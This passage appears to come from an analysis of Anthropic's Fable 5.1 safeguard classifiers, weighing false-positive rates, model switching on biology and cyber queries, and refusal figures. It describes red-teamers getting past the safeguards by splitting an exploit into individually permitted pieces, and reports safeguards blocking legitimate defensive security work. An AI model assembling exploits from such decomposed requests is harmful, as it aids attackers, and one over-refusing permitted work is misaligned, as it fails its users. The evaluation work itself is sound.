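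The first major revision came in August, when Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. Users would see far fewer switches when asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity.

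Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the interventions as a major criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told the outlet that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. One founder's account can't show how many customers left, but a company that counted only the value of each blocked request would miss this kind of loss.

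These figures are hard to use in an expected-cost calculation because the 5% is a share of sessions, not requests, and it includes correct flags as well as mistaken ones. If a session had 20 requests and flags were independent, a 5% rate per session would mean flagging about 0.26% of requests. Flags probably cluster within sessions, so the rate per request could be higher.

The 60% reduction in false positives combines a more permissive policy with a more accurate classifier. Anthropic attributes it partly to allowing people to use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities. If searches for vulnerabilities had made up 40 of every 100 false positives, permitting them would remove those 40 without making the classifier any better at telling attackers from defenders. Improved accuracy would account for only the other 20 of the 60 removed. A company whose staff never search for vulnerabilities would then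 see a much smaller improvement than one whose staff do it all day.

The *System Card* also reports that the model refused 0% of harmless requests through the API and 0.34% on Claude.ai. Anthropic measured these rates without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so they show how often the model itself refuses and are not the guardrail's false-positive rate.

The detection results look strong but have limits. The classifiers flagged essentially everything in Anthropic's set of harmful cyber examples, so that set is too easy to show further improvements. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

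They reported 11 possible ways around the safeguards. In ten of these, they divided a task into pieces that the policy allows, such as explaining a type of vulnerability or writing a small tool. Four of the ten attempts ended in a working exploit, always with help from a less capable model. None of those pieces would count as a miss in a detection rate for single requests, because the policy permitted each one. Anthropic expects less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help.

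A company that builds on Claude now chooses a guardrail when it chooses a model. Fable 5.1 blocks defensive coding work less often than Fable 5 did but more often than Opus 5 does. Anthropic advises security teams that can't work within Fable 5.1's limits to use Opus 5 through its Cyber Verification Program until the program includes Mythos 5.1. A team with mostly security questions may therefore get more done with Opus 5, even though it is the weaker model. The team can check by giving both models a week of its past requests and counting how many tasks each one finishes, including those that Opus 4.8 takes over.
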